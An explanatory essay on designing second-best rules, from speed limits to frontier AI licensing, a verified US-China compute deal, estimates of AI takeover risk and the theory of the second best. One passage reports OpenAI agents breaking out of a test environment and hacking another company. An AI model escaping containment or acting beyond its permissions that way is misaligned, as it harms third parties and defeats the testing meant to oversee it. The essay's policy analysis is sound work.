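# Working backwards from an ideal regulation to an achievable second-best rule, and when an imperfect rule beats none

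## What it means to work backwards from an ideal rule

Regulators often know which rule they would choose if nothing stood in their way, but also know they cannot adopt it. Working backwards from this ideal rule means first describing it, then identifying what prevents its adoption and designing the best rule that can be adopted. That rule should still leave people better off than they would be without it.

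Speed limits are a familiar example. Ideally, every driver would go no faster than is safe for the road, the weather and the car. Some American states have written this into law almost word for word. The Kansas Legislature's *Basic rule governing speed of vehicles* (2020) forbids driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent under the conditions", given the hazards present. Police cannot enforce that rule on its own, because an officer at the roadside cannot work out the safe speed of each passing car. So Kansas also posts numerical limits, which are often wrong. The Kansas Highway Patrol warns that where the sign reads 70 miles per hour, the safe speed may be 45 in heavy rain, snow, ice or blowing dust. On an empty road at noon, a good driver in a good car could probably exceed 70 without harming anyone. Few people think these errors are a reason to take the signs down.

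In the 1990s Montana applied the ideal rule directly. Its law required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" for the conditions and set no numerical limit. The Montana Supreme Court struck down this provision in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) because an ordinary driver could not tell what it forbade. On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a patrol officer had clocked Stanko at a steady 85 miles per hour in a nearly new sports car, on a dry road with almost no traffic. The officer thought 85 was unreasonable but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The state's attorney general could not name one either, and confirmed that each of the roughly 190 officers on the road applied the rule by personal judgment. The court added that finding a reasonable speed for such a road requires calculating sight and stopping distances, which it considered work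 for highway engineers, who then post signs.

Montana went back to numeric speed limits, with a maximum of 75 mph on interstate highways. It is less clear whether the lack of a numeric limit had caused more deaths. The Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* reported 265 road deaths in 1997, the worst year since the early 1980s, and growing support for fixed limits. The Flathead Beacon's *The Legendary Montanabahn* (2015) found deaths mostly in line with the historical trend apart from that year, and attributed the law's end more to its vagueness than to safety. Because only one year stands out, the case is weak evidence about deaths and much better evidence that officials could not apply the rule evenly.

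Other states combine the ideal with a posted limit. The Arizona Legislature's *Reasonable and prudent speed; prima facie evidence; exceptions* lowers the posted maximum to whatever speed is reasonable and prudent at curves, hillcrests and narrow roads and in bad weather. This works only if most people cooperate. The Texas transport department's *Basic Speed Law* bases the rule on the belief that most motorists will adjust their driving properly if they know the conditions around them.

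### The basic terms

The *ideal rule*, or first-best, is the rule one would choose without constraints of knowledge, enforcement or politics. The *second-best rule* is the best rule available when at least one feature of the ideal cannot be achieved. The term comes from welfare economics, where Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave it a formal theory in 1956. An imperfect rule is second-best only if no better rule is achievable. A speed limit of 70 on a road where engineers would have chosen 50 is imperfect but not second-best, because a better limit was available.

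A speed limit uses speed as a *proxy* for danger. A proxy is a measurable quantity that regulators control in place of the thing they care about. Radar can easily measure speed but not danger.

A *binding constraint* is an obstacle whose removal would allow a better rule. For the ideal speed rule, the binding constraint is knowledge of the safe speed. With twice as many patrol cars, police would catch more people breaking the posted limit, but they still could not say what the safe speed was. A reliable device in every car that computed and logged the safe speed would remove this constraint, and a state with such devices could reasonably drop the signs.

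A designer who knows which constraint stands in the way of the ideal rule knows where to put effort. Suppose a proposed rule requires developers to submit their AI models for government testing before release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), such a requirement is only as effective as the capacity of the testing agency allows. Here that agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. If that is right, money for staff and tools could strengthen the rule far more than redrafting the legal text would.

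### Doing nothing is a forecast

*Doing nothing*, which analysts also call the baseline, means leaving existing law and its expected course unchanged. It is easily confused with present conditions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the proposed rule. Its analysts describe the present, project it forward by accounting for technology, prices, consumer behavior, and existing programs, and compare that future with the one in which the rule applies. If brakes are improving every year, road deaths will probably fall even without a new speed limit, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that decline to the limit.

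The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) requires officials to compare a proposal with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if it does not go ahead. Officials must keep this benchmark on the shortlist even if it fails to meet the proposal's objectives, though they drop any other option that fails to do so. Agencies do not always describe this baseline well. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, reported scores for how well US agencies had described the world without their rules between 2008 and 2010. The average was 2.4 out of 5. Of 72 rules, 15 scored one, meaning that the agency had asserted a baseline without analysis or evidence, and four scored zero.

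The baseline for AI has moved quickly, even without new statutes from Congress. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026) reported this as a sharp change of stance in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. By August, officials had settled the framework for these previews, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House. In early December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by January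 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Suppose Congress now considered a law requiring outside audits. Compared with the situation in May 2026, the requirement would have been new. Compared with December, it would add legal force, perhaps a deadline, and coverage of developers that signed no pledge. Those additions may be very valuable, since companies can abandon a pledge, and a forecast has to include the chance that the pledges fail. But the gain would still be smaller than if the same law had passed seven months earlier. Courts can also change the baseline. Liability compensates people after a harm, but as Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy*, the prospect of paying also pushes companies to prevent harm, so one large judgment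 could change what developers do without a new statute.

### Two mistakes

It is a mistake to reject a useful rule because it falls short of the ideal. A speed limit may be too high in fog, too low on an empty interstate, and the same for cars with good tires and worn ones, but these defects are not a reason to abolish it unless the road would be better with no limit. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized this habit of comparing real arrangements with ideal ones.

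The opposite mistake is to accept a rule just because it resembles the ideal. Montana's statute resembled the ideal about as closely as a statute can, but drivers could not tell when they were breaking it. The same mistake is possible with AI proposals. A principle that developers should be liable for severe harms sounds like part of an ideal regime. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a blueprint with such a principle and judged that the principle's force would depend on someone turning it into a workable standard, which the blueprint had not done.

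Whether doing too little is a good reason to reject a rule depends on what the rule would replace. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published the draft of a federal AI law. A safety group complained that it did too little against the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That alone is no reason to prefer having no rule. But the draft would also have set aside state laws on AI model development for three years, and if those laws were doing more than the federal one would, the complaint is a good reason to reject the draft.

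### Terms from AI regulation

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Institute for Security and Technology estimated that roughly five companies were building such models, few enough that a government-run testing program might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, written as a power of ten, so 10^26 operations is ten times as many as 10^25. Lawmakers use such figures to decide which models a rule covers.

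An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it can break into a computer network. An *audit* is an outsider's check on whether the developer follows its own safety plan and whether its evidence holds up. A company can pass its audit even if its model does badly on an evaluation, as long as the company reported the result honestly and acted on it as its plan required. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July from one part of their draft, would have required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

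Under *approval regulation*, or licensing, a company may not release a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would do this for advanced AI models. The June executive order also gives the government a review period before release, but it is not approval regulation because companies take part by choice and the government gains no authority to block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains.

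A *transparency law* makes developers disclose their safety plans and incidents, but doesn't require them to get permission before releasing a model. The main American examples are California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and face civil penalties if they don't. Curl and Rozenshtein think the two laws together are beginning to work as a de facto national standard, which makes them part of the baseline for any federal bill.

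The choice between approval and transparency depends partly on the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein class licensing and testing before release as preventive, and incident reporting as a response. Prevention is worth more when the damage can't be undone, but it requires officials to predict harms and can restrict too much, which is a serious problem for a technology with so many uses. Responding lets a society learn from what goes wrong, but only after people have been harmed. Opinion has swung between approval and transparency. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI once openly called for licensing, and finds an emerging consensus since then on published safety frameworks. By December 2026, a Senate bill again included licensing.

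*Preemption* means that a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own, possibly stricter, rules. The June draft contained a three-year preemption clause, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as aimed at state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change.

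### Why frontier AI makes the question pressing

Nobody can measure a model's danger the way radar measures a car's speed. Curl and Rozenshtein compare a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what someone builds around it, and the skills that help a defender find a software flaw also help an attacker. Models also change within months. By March 2026, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, coding systems had gone from completing a programmer's lines to writing code with minimal oversight. Legislation moves far more slowly. Colorado enacted an AI law in May 2024 and then delayed its provisions until at least June 2026. In Congress, eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven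 weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats as fast, but in December it was still a bill. Even after a law passes, it may not apply for a long time. Most of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the current proposals, would take effect only after 18 months. Waiting for a better rule therefore has drawbacks, and so does adopting one that fits only this year's models.

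### The order of the work

Working backwards starts with describing the ideal rule in enough detail to show its separate parts, and identifying the obstacle that blocks each one. Planners use the term backcasting for this kind of reasoning from a desirable future back to the steps that would lead there. The next step is to work out how losing one part changes the rest, because a provision that does good within the ideal rule can do harm without the others. It makes sense to pick a proxy only after that, since the right thing to measure depends on which parts remain.

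The designer then compares the candidate rule with the forecast of doing nothing and looks for perverse effects. A rule *backfires* when it leaves safety lower than it would have been with no rule, as a speed limit might if drivers took it as a guarantee that the road was safe at that speed. Other effects appear only later, when the rule changes what the next legislature can do. An adopted rule produces *lock-in* if it makes a stronger rule less likely, and it is a *stepping stone* if it makes a stronger rule more likely.

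## Describing the ideal rule and finding what blocks it

A designer can learn from an ideal rule only if it is described in enough detail to show where it fails. Planners get that detail through backcasting, a method from environmental planning. They choose a desirable future and work out what would have to happen to reach it, whereas forecasting starts from current conditions and predicts what will probably happen. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed backcasting for studying changes 20 to 100 years ahead, mainly in national environment and development policy.

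In Robinson's version, the analyst settles the objectives and turns them into goals, constraints and targets for an end date. The analyst then describes the present system, lists the outside factors the plan cannot influence, writes a scenario connecting the present to the targets, and studies its effects. Working backwards from the end date, the analyst asks what must already be true shortly before it, then what must be true before that, until reaching something a person could do this year.

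The end state for an AI licensing rule might be that, from January 2032, no company may release a frontier model in the United States until a federal agency has accepted evidence about its dangers. Shortly before that date, the agency needs staff who can judge such evidence and have had some practice. Before they can practice, somebody has to develop tests that predict how a model will behave outside the laboratory. The agency also needs legal power to demand the results, so Congress has to pass a statute that defines which models it covers. The first steps, starting now, are to research tests, hire staff and draft the statute.

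The analyst then checks whether each step would lead to the next and whether the people who must take it have a reason to. Congress could probably fund enough staff within a few years, but it cannot ensure that a test nobody knows how to build will be ready by a fixed date. If every other step would work, the missing test is the binding constraint, and a bigger hiring budget would not bring the rule closer.

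The results of backcasting, or working backwards from a desired future, are most useful for near-term choices. *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, from the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency (PBL), describes it as a way to find the decisions that keep a distant goal achievable, such as decisions about city layout, taxes or the power grid. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends backcasting when officials do not know how to reach a goal or whether they can. DPMC also advises them to explore the range of possible futures separately first, because otherwise the desired future tends to be today's world with small improvements.

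### Two attempts on AI

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that the research organization RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on June 12, 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. The organizers gave them two pictures of 2045 in which AI had helped people flourish. In one, a highly decentralized society used an AI tool for local production and direct democracy. In the other, people with AI enhancements lived in harmony with people without them. Participants had to explain how the world got there, including which actions between 2025 and 2030 had mattered and which surprises had helped or hurt. To keep the discussion realistic, the organizers also presented three historical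 case studies, on machines that displaced workers, on electricity and economic growth, and on the monopolies of the late nineteenth century.

The workshop participants came away with directions for policy, such as watching for monopoly in the AI industry, making regulation more flexible and cooperating across borders, but none was specific enough for a legislature to adopt or reject. Lempert and colleagues recommend that future participants write their own scenarios, that the scenarios contain more detail and data, and that organizers design the exercise to measure whether the history helps. The workshop also deliberately left out catastrophes, so it could not show what blocks a rule against them.

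Researchers in Hungary had run a longer exercise in the summer of 2022, with a panel from business, universities and civil society. On the first of two workshop days, participants wrote headlines for an ideal future, which the researchers merged into a single vision. On the second, small groups set goals for 2060 in four areas and worked out the steps needed by 2050, 2040 and 2025. The researchers then mapped the panel's reasoning, with arrows showing which factors influence which. Ten factors directly influenced individual well-being, which the panel treated as the purpose of the whole system.

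Some factors on the map had only outgoing arrows, meaning participants thought the ideal future depended on them but did not explain what would bring them about. One was that people would keep overseeing and steering AI development even once AI could develop itself. This is probably the most important entry on the map for anyone designing a rule, because a frontier AI law is supposed to secure roughly that kind of human oversight. A backcast that ends in such an assumption is incomplete because it does not trace the steps back to the present. The panelists were also all white, and all but one were male. A different group might have chosen another ideal.

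### Running the proposal forward

A backcaster starts from the desired outcome, which makes it easy to assume that everyone cooperates. *Scenario scrutiny* checks that assumption by working forward. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the nonprofit AI Futures Project challenges people with AI proposals to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At every step, the writer asks what happens next and whether each government or company has already done whatever best serves its interests.

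Some proposals, such as a call for the "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI, turn out to have little content when their supporters have to write down who does what. Others rely on someone ignoring an incentive, for example by assuming that a country will sign a treaty and never look for a way out of it. The AI Futures Project found a similar gap in its own work when it wanted a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. A robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and much of that technology did not exist. The group added a crash program to develop it, which also changed what it recommends doing now.

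Examining a sensible rule closely can also reveal that it misses the main danger. Suppose a company's unreleased AI speeds up its research fiftyfold, the company is unsure whether it can trust the system, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would probably do little to change what the company does next. The AI Futures Project accepts that a modest measure does not have to solve everything, and that liability might still help with other harms.

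A proposal that works in one story has only met a minimum standard. It may fail in others, and detail makes a story feel more likely than it is. The method is also weaker where leaders do not pursue their country's interests consistently, an objection one reader raised using President Trump's tariffs as the example.

### An ideal borrowed from drug regulation

People who want to license AI often have the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, stress that approval regulation combines the power to make a firm test its product with the power to refuse the next step, such as release, based on the results. A duty to report test results, like the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, falls short because it doesn't let the government refuse that step.

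A drug company tests a new molecule on animals, then on healthy volunteers for toxicity, then on patients for safety and effectiveness. The FDA sees the results at about the same time as the company and uses this large body of evidence to decide whether to approve the drug. After approval, it can request more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the agency's standard is usually higher than their own. They also want to keep the agency's good opinion, since much of their profit comes from their newest drugs and the next one will need approval too.

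The AI counterpart would similarly include a definition of the models covered, tests that the regulator specifies and can observe, a decision before release, and monitoring with the power to recall models. Proposals differ on whether a company would need the license to train a model, release it, or run a large data center.

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make drug approval work. The regulator can identify the product and the firm responsible for it. It can tell when a firm is developing or testing something new, and it has methods for measuring the risks. The industry is small enough to track, and doctors and insurers help keep unapproved drugs out of ordinary medicine.

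Frontier AI comes closest on the number of firms, which is very small. But other businesses adapt the firms' models and build products on them, so it is hard to define the regulated product or say who is responsible for it. The largest gap is probably in measuring risk. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong. They have specific measurements and statistics for harms such as liver damage, and harms usually appear often enough in trials for reviewers to estimate their frequency. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell describe "Knightian uncertainty", in which nobody has a sound basis for assigning probabilities to the harms.

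AI systems can also cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discusses the incident in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A veto over release would not have stopped it, because it happened during testing, so an ideal licensing rule would also have to cover testing and internal use.

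These gaps do not prove that licensing is impossible, because drug regulation helped create some of the conditions it depends on. The FDA knows about drug trials partly because the law requires every drug under study in the United States to have an investigational status. Its review standards also developed alongside pharmacology and the methods of cancer researchers at the National Cancer Institute. An AI law could likewise make companies register their models and tests, which would probably solve much of the visibility problem. The regulator would still not know which tests to require, and Carpenter and Ezell think regulators will have to learn that partly by experimenting with weaker rules.

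### An ideal that includes China

An American license would not bind a developer in China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes an ideal that covers both countries. Its "Plan A", which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", is a verified deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. In the group's scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the message as slowing superintelligence down so the world is ready for it.

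Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the checking would work. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and manufacture. They would then locate existing chips through customer records and by finding data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. All the chips, new and existing, would go into data centers that the other country could inspect, with equipment to monitor what the chips are doing. Both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts while researchers work on making more powerful systems safe.

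Kokotajlo adds that companies would have to publish how they train their models, and that several companies in several countries would be allowed to reach a similar level. The deal would also have to be reversible. Computing power would keep growing while the deal lasted, so if the deal collapsed, the new race could start with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as the old one. The plan would therefore make data centers built after the deal began easy to destroy, for example by giving the rival country a kill switch or building them in third countries.

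The plan's pace also has a reason. Arms agreements tend to break down, and a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips might become dangerous after a decade or so. As hardware and training methods improve, a university-sized computer might eventually be enough to train a dangerous system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a stricter ideal. The agreement would also rely on tracking chips, but it would ban some research outright and halt dangerous advances until AI development could proceed safely.

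In Plan A's scenario, the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. This is a reasonable way to test whether China would accept the deal and comply with it, but it reveals little about whether an American president would propose the deal or Congress would support it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 percent.

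### Which obstacles can move

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues call a rule technically feasible if experts agree on methods that would achieve what it requires, and institutionally feasible if the executive branch has the capacity to carry it out. They deliberately leave political feasibility aside. Adding politics and, for agreements between countries, verification gives four kinds of constraint on an ideal rule for frontier AI.

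| Constraint | Example | Can it move? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No test shows that a model is safe in every use | Partly, but not by a set date | Years of research |
| Institutions | A licensing agency needs experts and access to models | Yes, within a few years | Salaries, computing and training |
| Politics | Congress has passed no frontier AI law | Yes, but unpredictably | Advocacy, concessions and delay |
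| International verification | The United States and China cannot reliably check each other's AI training | Perhaps, for the largest data centers | Billions of dollars, one or two years of development, and foreign inspectors |

Research can help with some knowledge constraints more than others. Guha and colleagues give the example of reliably marking AI-written text, which may not be possible yet but might become so with more research. Fairness is harder because its several technical definitions can conflict, so somebody has to choose among them. Licensing is similarly difficult because a single safety standard would have to make sense for every use of a general-purpose model.

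Institutions are probably the easiest obstacle to change. Guha and colleagues, writing around the time of the 2023 executive order, found no agency well placed or funded to audit AI. By the summer of 2026 the government was reviewing models that companies shared voluntarily, but its legal authority had not grown to match. Politics is therefore a larger part of what blocks an American licensing rule than it was three years earlier. But politics is changing too, and by mid-2026 about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023, though they would not necessarily vote for a license.

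Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that the main obstacles are structural, at least for rules on developing AI rather than using it. Nuclear inspectors can look for reactors, enrichment plants and uranium, but a model is software that someone can copy in seconds. From the outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks like forecasting the weather. States also have strong reasons to cheat on any agreement, since AI brings military and economic power. Open societies would comply visibly, while authoritarian governments could comply or not as they pleased. Even a willing government would struggle to keep limits in place, because AI could also improve cancer diagnosis and speed up drug development, and voters want both. Koonin would settle for stronger defenses against misuse and some transparency and accountability for whoever leads the field.

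On verification, Koonin and Kokotajlo are partly talking about different things. A 70-billion-parameter model is far smaller than a frontier model. Kokotajlo claims that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that governments could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new one. If so, a rule that has to catch only the largest projects may be enforceable even though a rule that has to catch every capable model is not. But this could change. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers could discover a training method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough, and wanted restrictions on publishing such research. A defender of the plan replied that these restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

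Koonin's point about self-interest is harder to answer. The AI Futures Project thinks China might accept a deal because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. That argument weakens if China catches up. In the group's stories about failed negotiations, talks collapse because the United States will not let China check American compliance, so the United States is part of the obstacle. The point about benefits is strongest against a long general halt. Plan A would allow the economy to grow very quickly, and even the stricter 2025 proposal would preserve access to current AI applications.

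### The rungs below the ideal

Between a verified deal and an unrestrained race there are several intermediate strategies. Kokotajlo describes the options a president might face in 2028 or 2029:

- **Plan D**, for "do nothing" or "default": companies race to automate AI research, and the government works with them to stay ahead of China.
- **Plan C**: the United States still races, but gives up part of its lead for safety rules. These can cost only a few months, or China would overtake it.
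- **Plan B**: the same, with efforts to hold China back, possibly including sabotage.
- **Plan A**: the verified deal with China.

Another option, Plan S, would shut down the development of more advanced AI. Kokotajlo considers it a serious alternative to Plan A.

Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of *AI 2040*, had earlier used the letters for a scale of how hard the world tries to prevent disaster. Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company working to implement safety measures, and Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement. Greenblatt tentatively estimated the risk of AI taking over at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A, with intermediate risks for the plans in between. If these figures are even roughly right, small improvements in a government's strategy could matter a great deal.

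There are good reasons to distrust these estimates. Greenblatt has since raised the Plan A estimate to about 19 percent, which lowers the relative reduction in risk from 84 percent to 58 percent. The figures are one person's judgment about an event that has never happened, and Greenblatt helped write the plan they support. They also depend heavily on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, which nobody knows. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent, but this is not independent confirmation because the two worked on the plan together.

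Even if every estimate were accurate, the gap between 45 and 7 percent would overstate what a government would gain by switching plans while everything else stayed the same. A world that adopts Plan A probably has more cautious governments and better-informed leaders than one that stays with Plan D, and some of the difference in risk would come from those advantages. The order of the plans is also uncertain. Plan B adds conflict with China to Plan C, and whether that makes the world safer depends on how China responds.

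Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, since Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. One proposal would require companies to devote 80 percent of their computing power to serving customers and at most 20 percent to research. Others would track chips and protect whistleblowers. The United States could adopt any of these without a treaty, though each was designed as part of a larger plan.

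## Why one piece of the ideal rule can do harm on its own

Plan A's easily destroyed data centers make sense only as part of the deal with China, because they remove much of the reward for breaking it. If the United States built them without a deal, it would give a rival the means to shut down the American AI industry and get nothing in return. Few people would make that mistake, but planners often make a milder one. When they cannot get the whole ideal, they tend to keep every part they can, assuming that more parts are better than fewer.

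The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that this assumption does not hold in general. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) gives an everyday example. If a cook plans a chocolate cake and finds there is no chocolate, it is best to buy a cake or make a different dessert, not to follow the rest of the recipe.

### The theorem and its proof

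Lipsey and Lancaster were young economists at the London School of Economics. Lipsey had been reading about customs unions, whose members drop tariffs on one another's goods but keep them on everyone else's. Removing only some tariffs can leave a country worse off, because buyers may switch from the cheapest foreign producer to a more expensive one inside the union. Lipsey noticed that economists kept finding the same pattern in different settings. Gradoz reports that, by Lipsey's account, Lancaster worked out a general proof in an afternoon.

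Lipsey and Lancaster's theory of the second best concerns any outcome that is best only if several conditions hold at once. If something prevents one condition from holding, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". "In general" here means usually, so a remaining condition may still be right, but a planner has to check.

The proof needs a little calculus. The version here simplifies the one in Wiens (2019), *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*. Take three activities, in amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃. Let W be the value of the result to society, and let R = 0 describe the combinations that the available resources allow. W₁ is the extra value from a little more of activity 1, and R₁ is the extra resources it uses. The planner maximizes

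L = W − λR

where λ is the value of having slightly more resources. At the best combination, a small change in any activity gains nothing, so W₁ = λR₁, W₂ = λR₂ and W₃ = λR₃. Dividing the first two equations by the third removes λ:

W₁/W₃ = R₁/R₃ and W₂/W₃ = R₂/R₃

These are the optimality conditions. The left side of each is the rate at which people would willingly swap one thing for another, and the right side is the rate at which the economy can turn one into the other. If people would give up two units of the third good for one more unit of the first, and making that unit means giving up only one unit of the third, the economy should make more of the first.

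Now suppose that something nobody can remove, such as a monopoly or a permanent tax, keeps the first condition from holding:

W₁/W₃ = k × R₁/R₃, where k is not 1

Let H be the left side minus the right side, so that the new constraint is H = 0. The planner now maximizes

L = W − βR − μH

where β and μ measure how much each constraint costs. Setting the effects of small changes in activities 2 and 3 to zero, and dividing as before, gives

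W₂/W₃ = (βR₂ + μH₂) / (βR₃ + μH₃)

In the ideal case, the right side was R₂/R₃. The two expressions match only if μ is zero, meaning the new constraint does no harm, or if H₂/R₂ equals H₃/R₃. Otherwise the planner should break the second condition too, even though nothing prevents it from holding. Changing activity 2 also affects the imbalance in activity 1, so it is usually worth giving up some efficiency in activity 2 to reduce the damage from that imbalance.

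In *Generality Versus Context Specificity* (2017), Lipsey works through an example with three goods, X, Y and Z, that consumers value equally. The government taxes Y at 10 percent and cannot change that. The best tax on Z would be zero if Y were untaxed, but with the tax on Y in place it is about 4.8 percent. With no tax, Z would be too cheap compared with Y, and with a 10 percent tax it would be too expensive compared with X, so the best rate lies in between. If Z already carries a tax of up to about 9.8 percent, abolishing it makes people worse off.

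The losses in this example are small, though. Leaving Z untaxed instead of taxing it at 4.8 percent costs people the equivalent of about 0.02 percent of their consumption. If the tax on Y were 100 percent, the best tax on Z would be about 33 percent, and leaving Z untaxed would cost about 1 percent of consumption.

The theorem applies when an obstacle distorts the trade-off between two things, as a monopoly does, but not when one of them is merely scarce. For example, Wiens imagines a planner who values freedom, equality and security, each measured from zero to one, and cannot have all three in full. In the model's ideal society, freedom is 0.67 and the other two are 0.76. If circumstances then cap equality at 0.6, the ideal formula for balancing freedom against security still holds.

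A planner who copied the ideal numbers would still go wrong under the cap, because the best level of security rises from 0.76 to 0.96. Leaving it at 0.76 gives up about 6 percent of the value society could have had. Wiens's example of a distorted trade-off is less convincing because its two balancing conditions reduce to the same equation. Breaking one therefore breaks the other, whereas the theorem is about conditions that could still hold. The general proof does not depend on this example.

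### A pollution tax that makes things worse

The standard remedy for pollution is a tax equal to the damage that each unit of output causes. This Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou, makes producers pay the full cost of what they make. In 1969 the economist James Buchanan pointed out that it can backfire if the polluter is a monopoly.

Suppose buyers will take Q units at a price of 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to make and causes 20 of pollution damage. The total benefit to buyers is 100Q − Q²/2 and the full cost is 40Q, so welfare is 60Q − Q²/2. Welfare is highest, at 1800, when output is 60.

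Competing firms ignore the pollution and sell at cost, so the price is 20, output is 80 and welfare is 1600. A tax of 20 raises the price to 40 and cuts output to 60, the level that maximizes welfare.

A monopolist produces until the revenue from one more unit, 100 − 2Q, falls to the cost of making it. Without the tax, it produces 40 units, already 20 below the best level. The tax of 20 cuts output to 30, further from that level.

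| Market | Output, no tax | Welfare, no tax | Output, tax of 20 | Welfare, tax of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 80 | 1600 | 60 | 1800 |
| Monopoly | 40 | 1600 | 30 | 1350 |

Breaking up the monopoly without taxing the pollution would not help either. Output would go from 20 too few to 20 too many, and welfare would stay at 1600. The two reforms together would raise welfare by 200, but the tax alone would lower it by 250.

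If the monopoly has to stay, the best policy is a subsidy of 40 per unit, which raises output to 60 and welfare to 1800. Few legislatures would vote to subsidize a polluting monopolist. If a subsidy is ruled out, the best tax is zero, because any positive tax reduces output that is already too low.

The result depends on the size of the damage and the degree of competition. If each unit did more than 40 of damage, even the monopolist would produce too much, and some tax would help. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, found that such taxes may still be useful when the departure from competition is small. In the example above, suppose that several firms each choose their output while taking the others' output as given. The tax of 20 then lowers welfare with five firms or fewer, makes no difference with six and raises welfare with seven or more. Even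 with seven firms, the best tax is only about 11.

### Redesigning what remains

An official who taxed the monopolist at 20 would have dropped the unattainable part of the ideal, competition, and kept the rest. The better method is to return to the original goal, take the monopoly as given, and work out the best tax again. The answer may be a smaller tax, no tax or a subsidy. According to Boadway's *Second‐Best Theory* (2017), modern work on second-best policy also starts from particular constraints, such as governments' limited information or the limited set of policies available to them, and asks what is best given those constraints.

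The same method applies to the ideal licensing rule for frontier AI. Suppose the missing part is a test that reliably predicts dangerous behavior. If a legislature deleted the test and kept the rest, the regulator could refuse release but would have little basis for deciding when to do so. It might approve almost everything, giving the models an official endorsement they had not earned, or it might block useful models more or less at random. A rule designed for a world without good tests would probably rely more on gradual release, incident reports and the power to recall a model, because these depend on observing what happens rather than predicting it. If the first serious incident could be irreversible, these measures would be a poor substitute, and a limit on which models companies may develop at all might be better.

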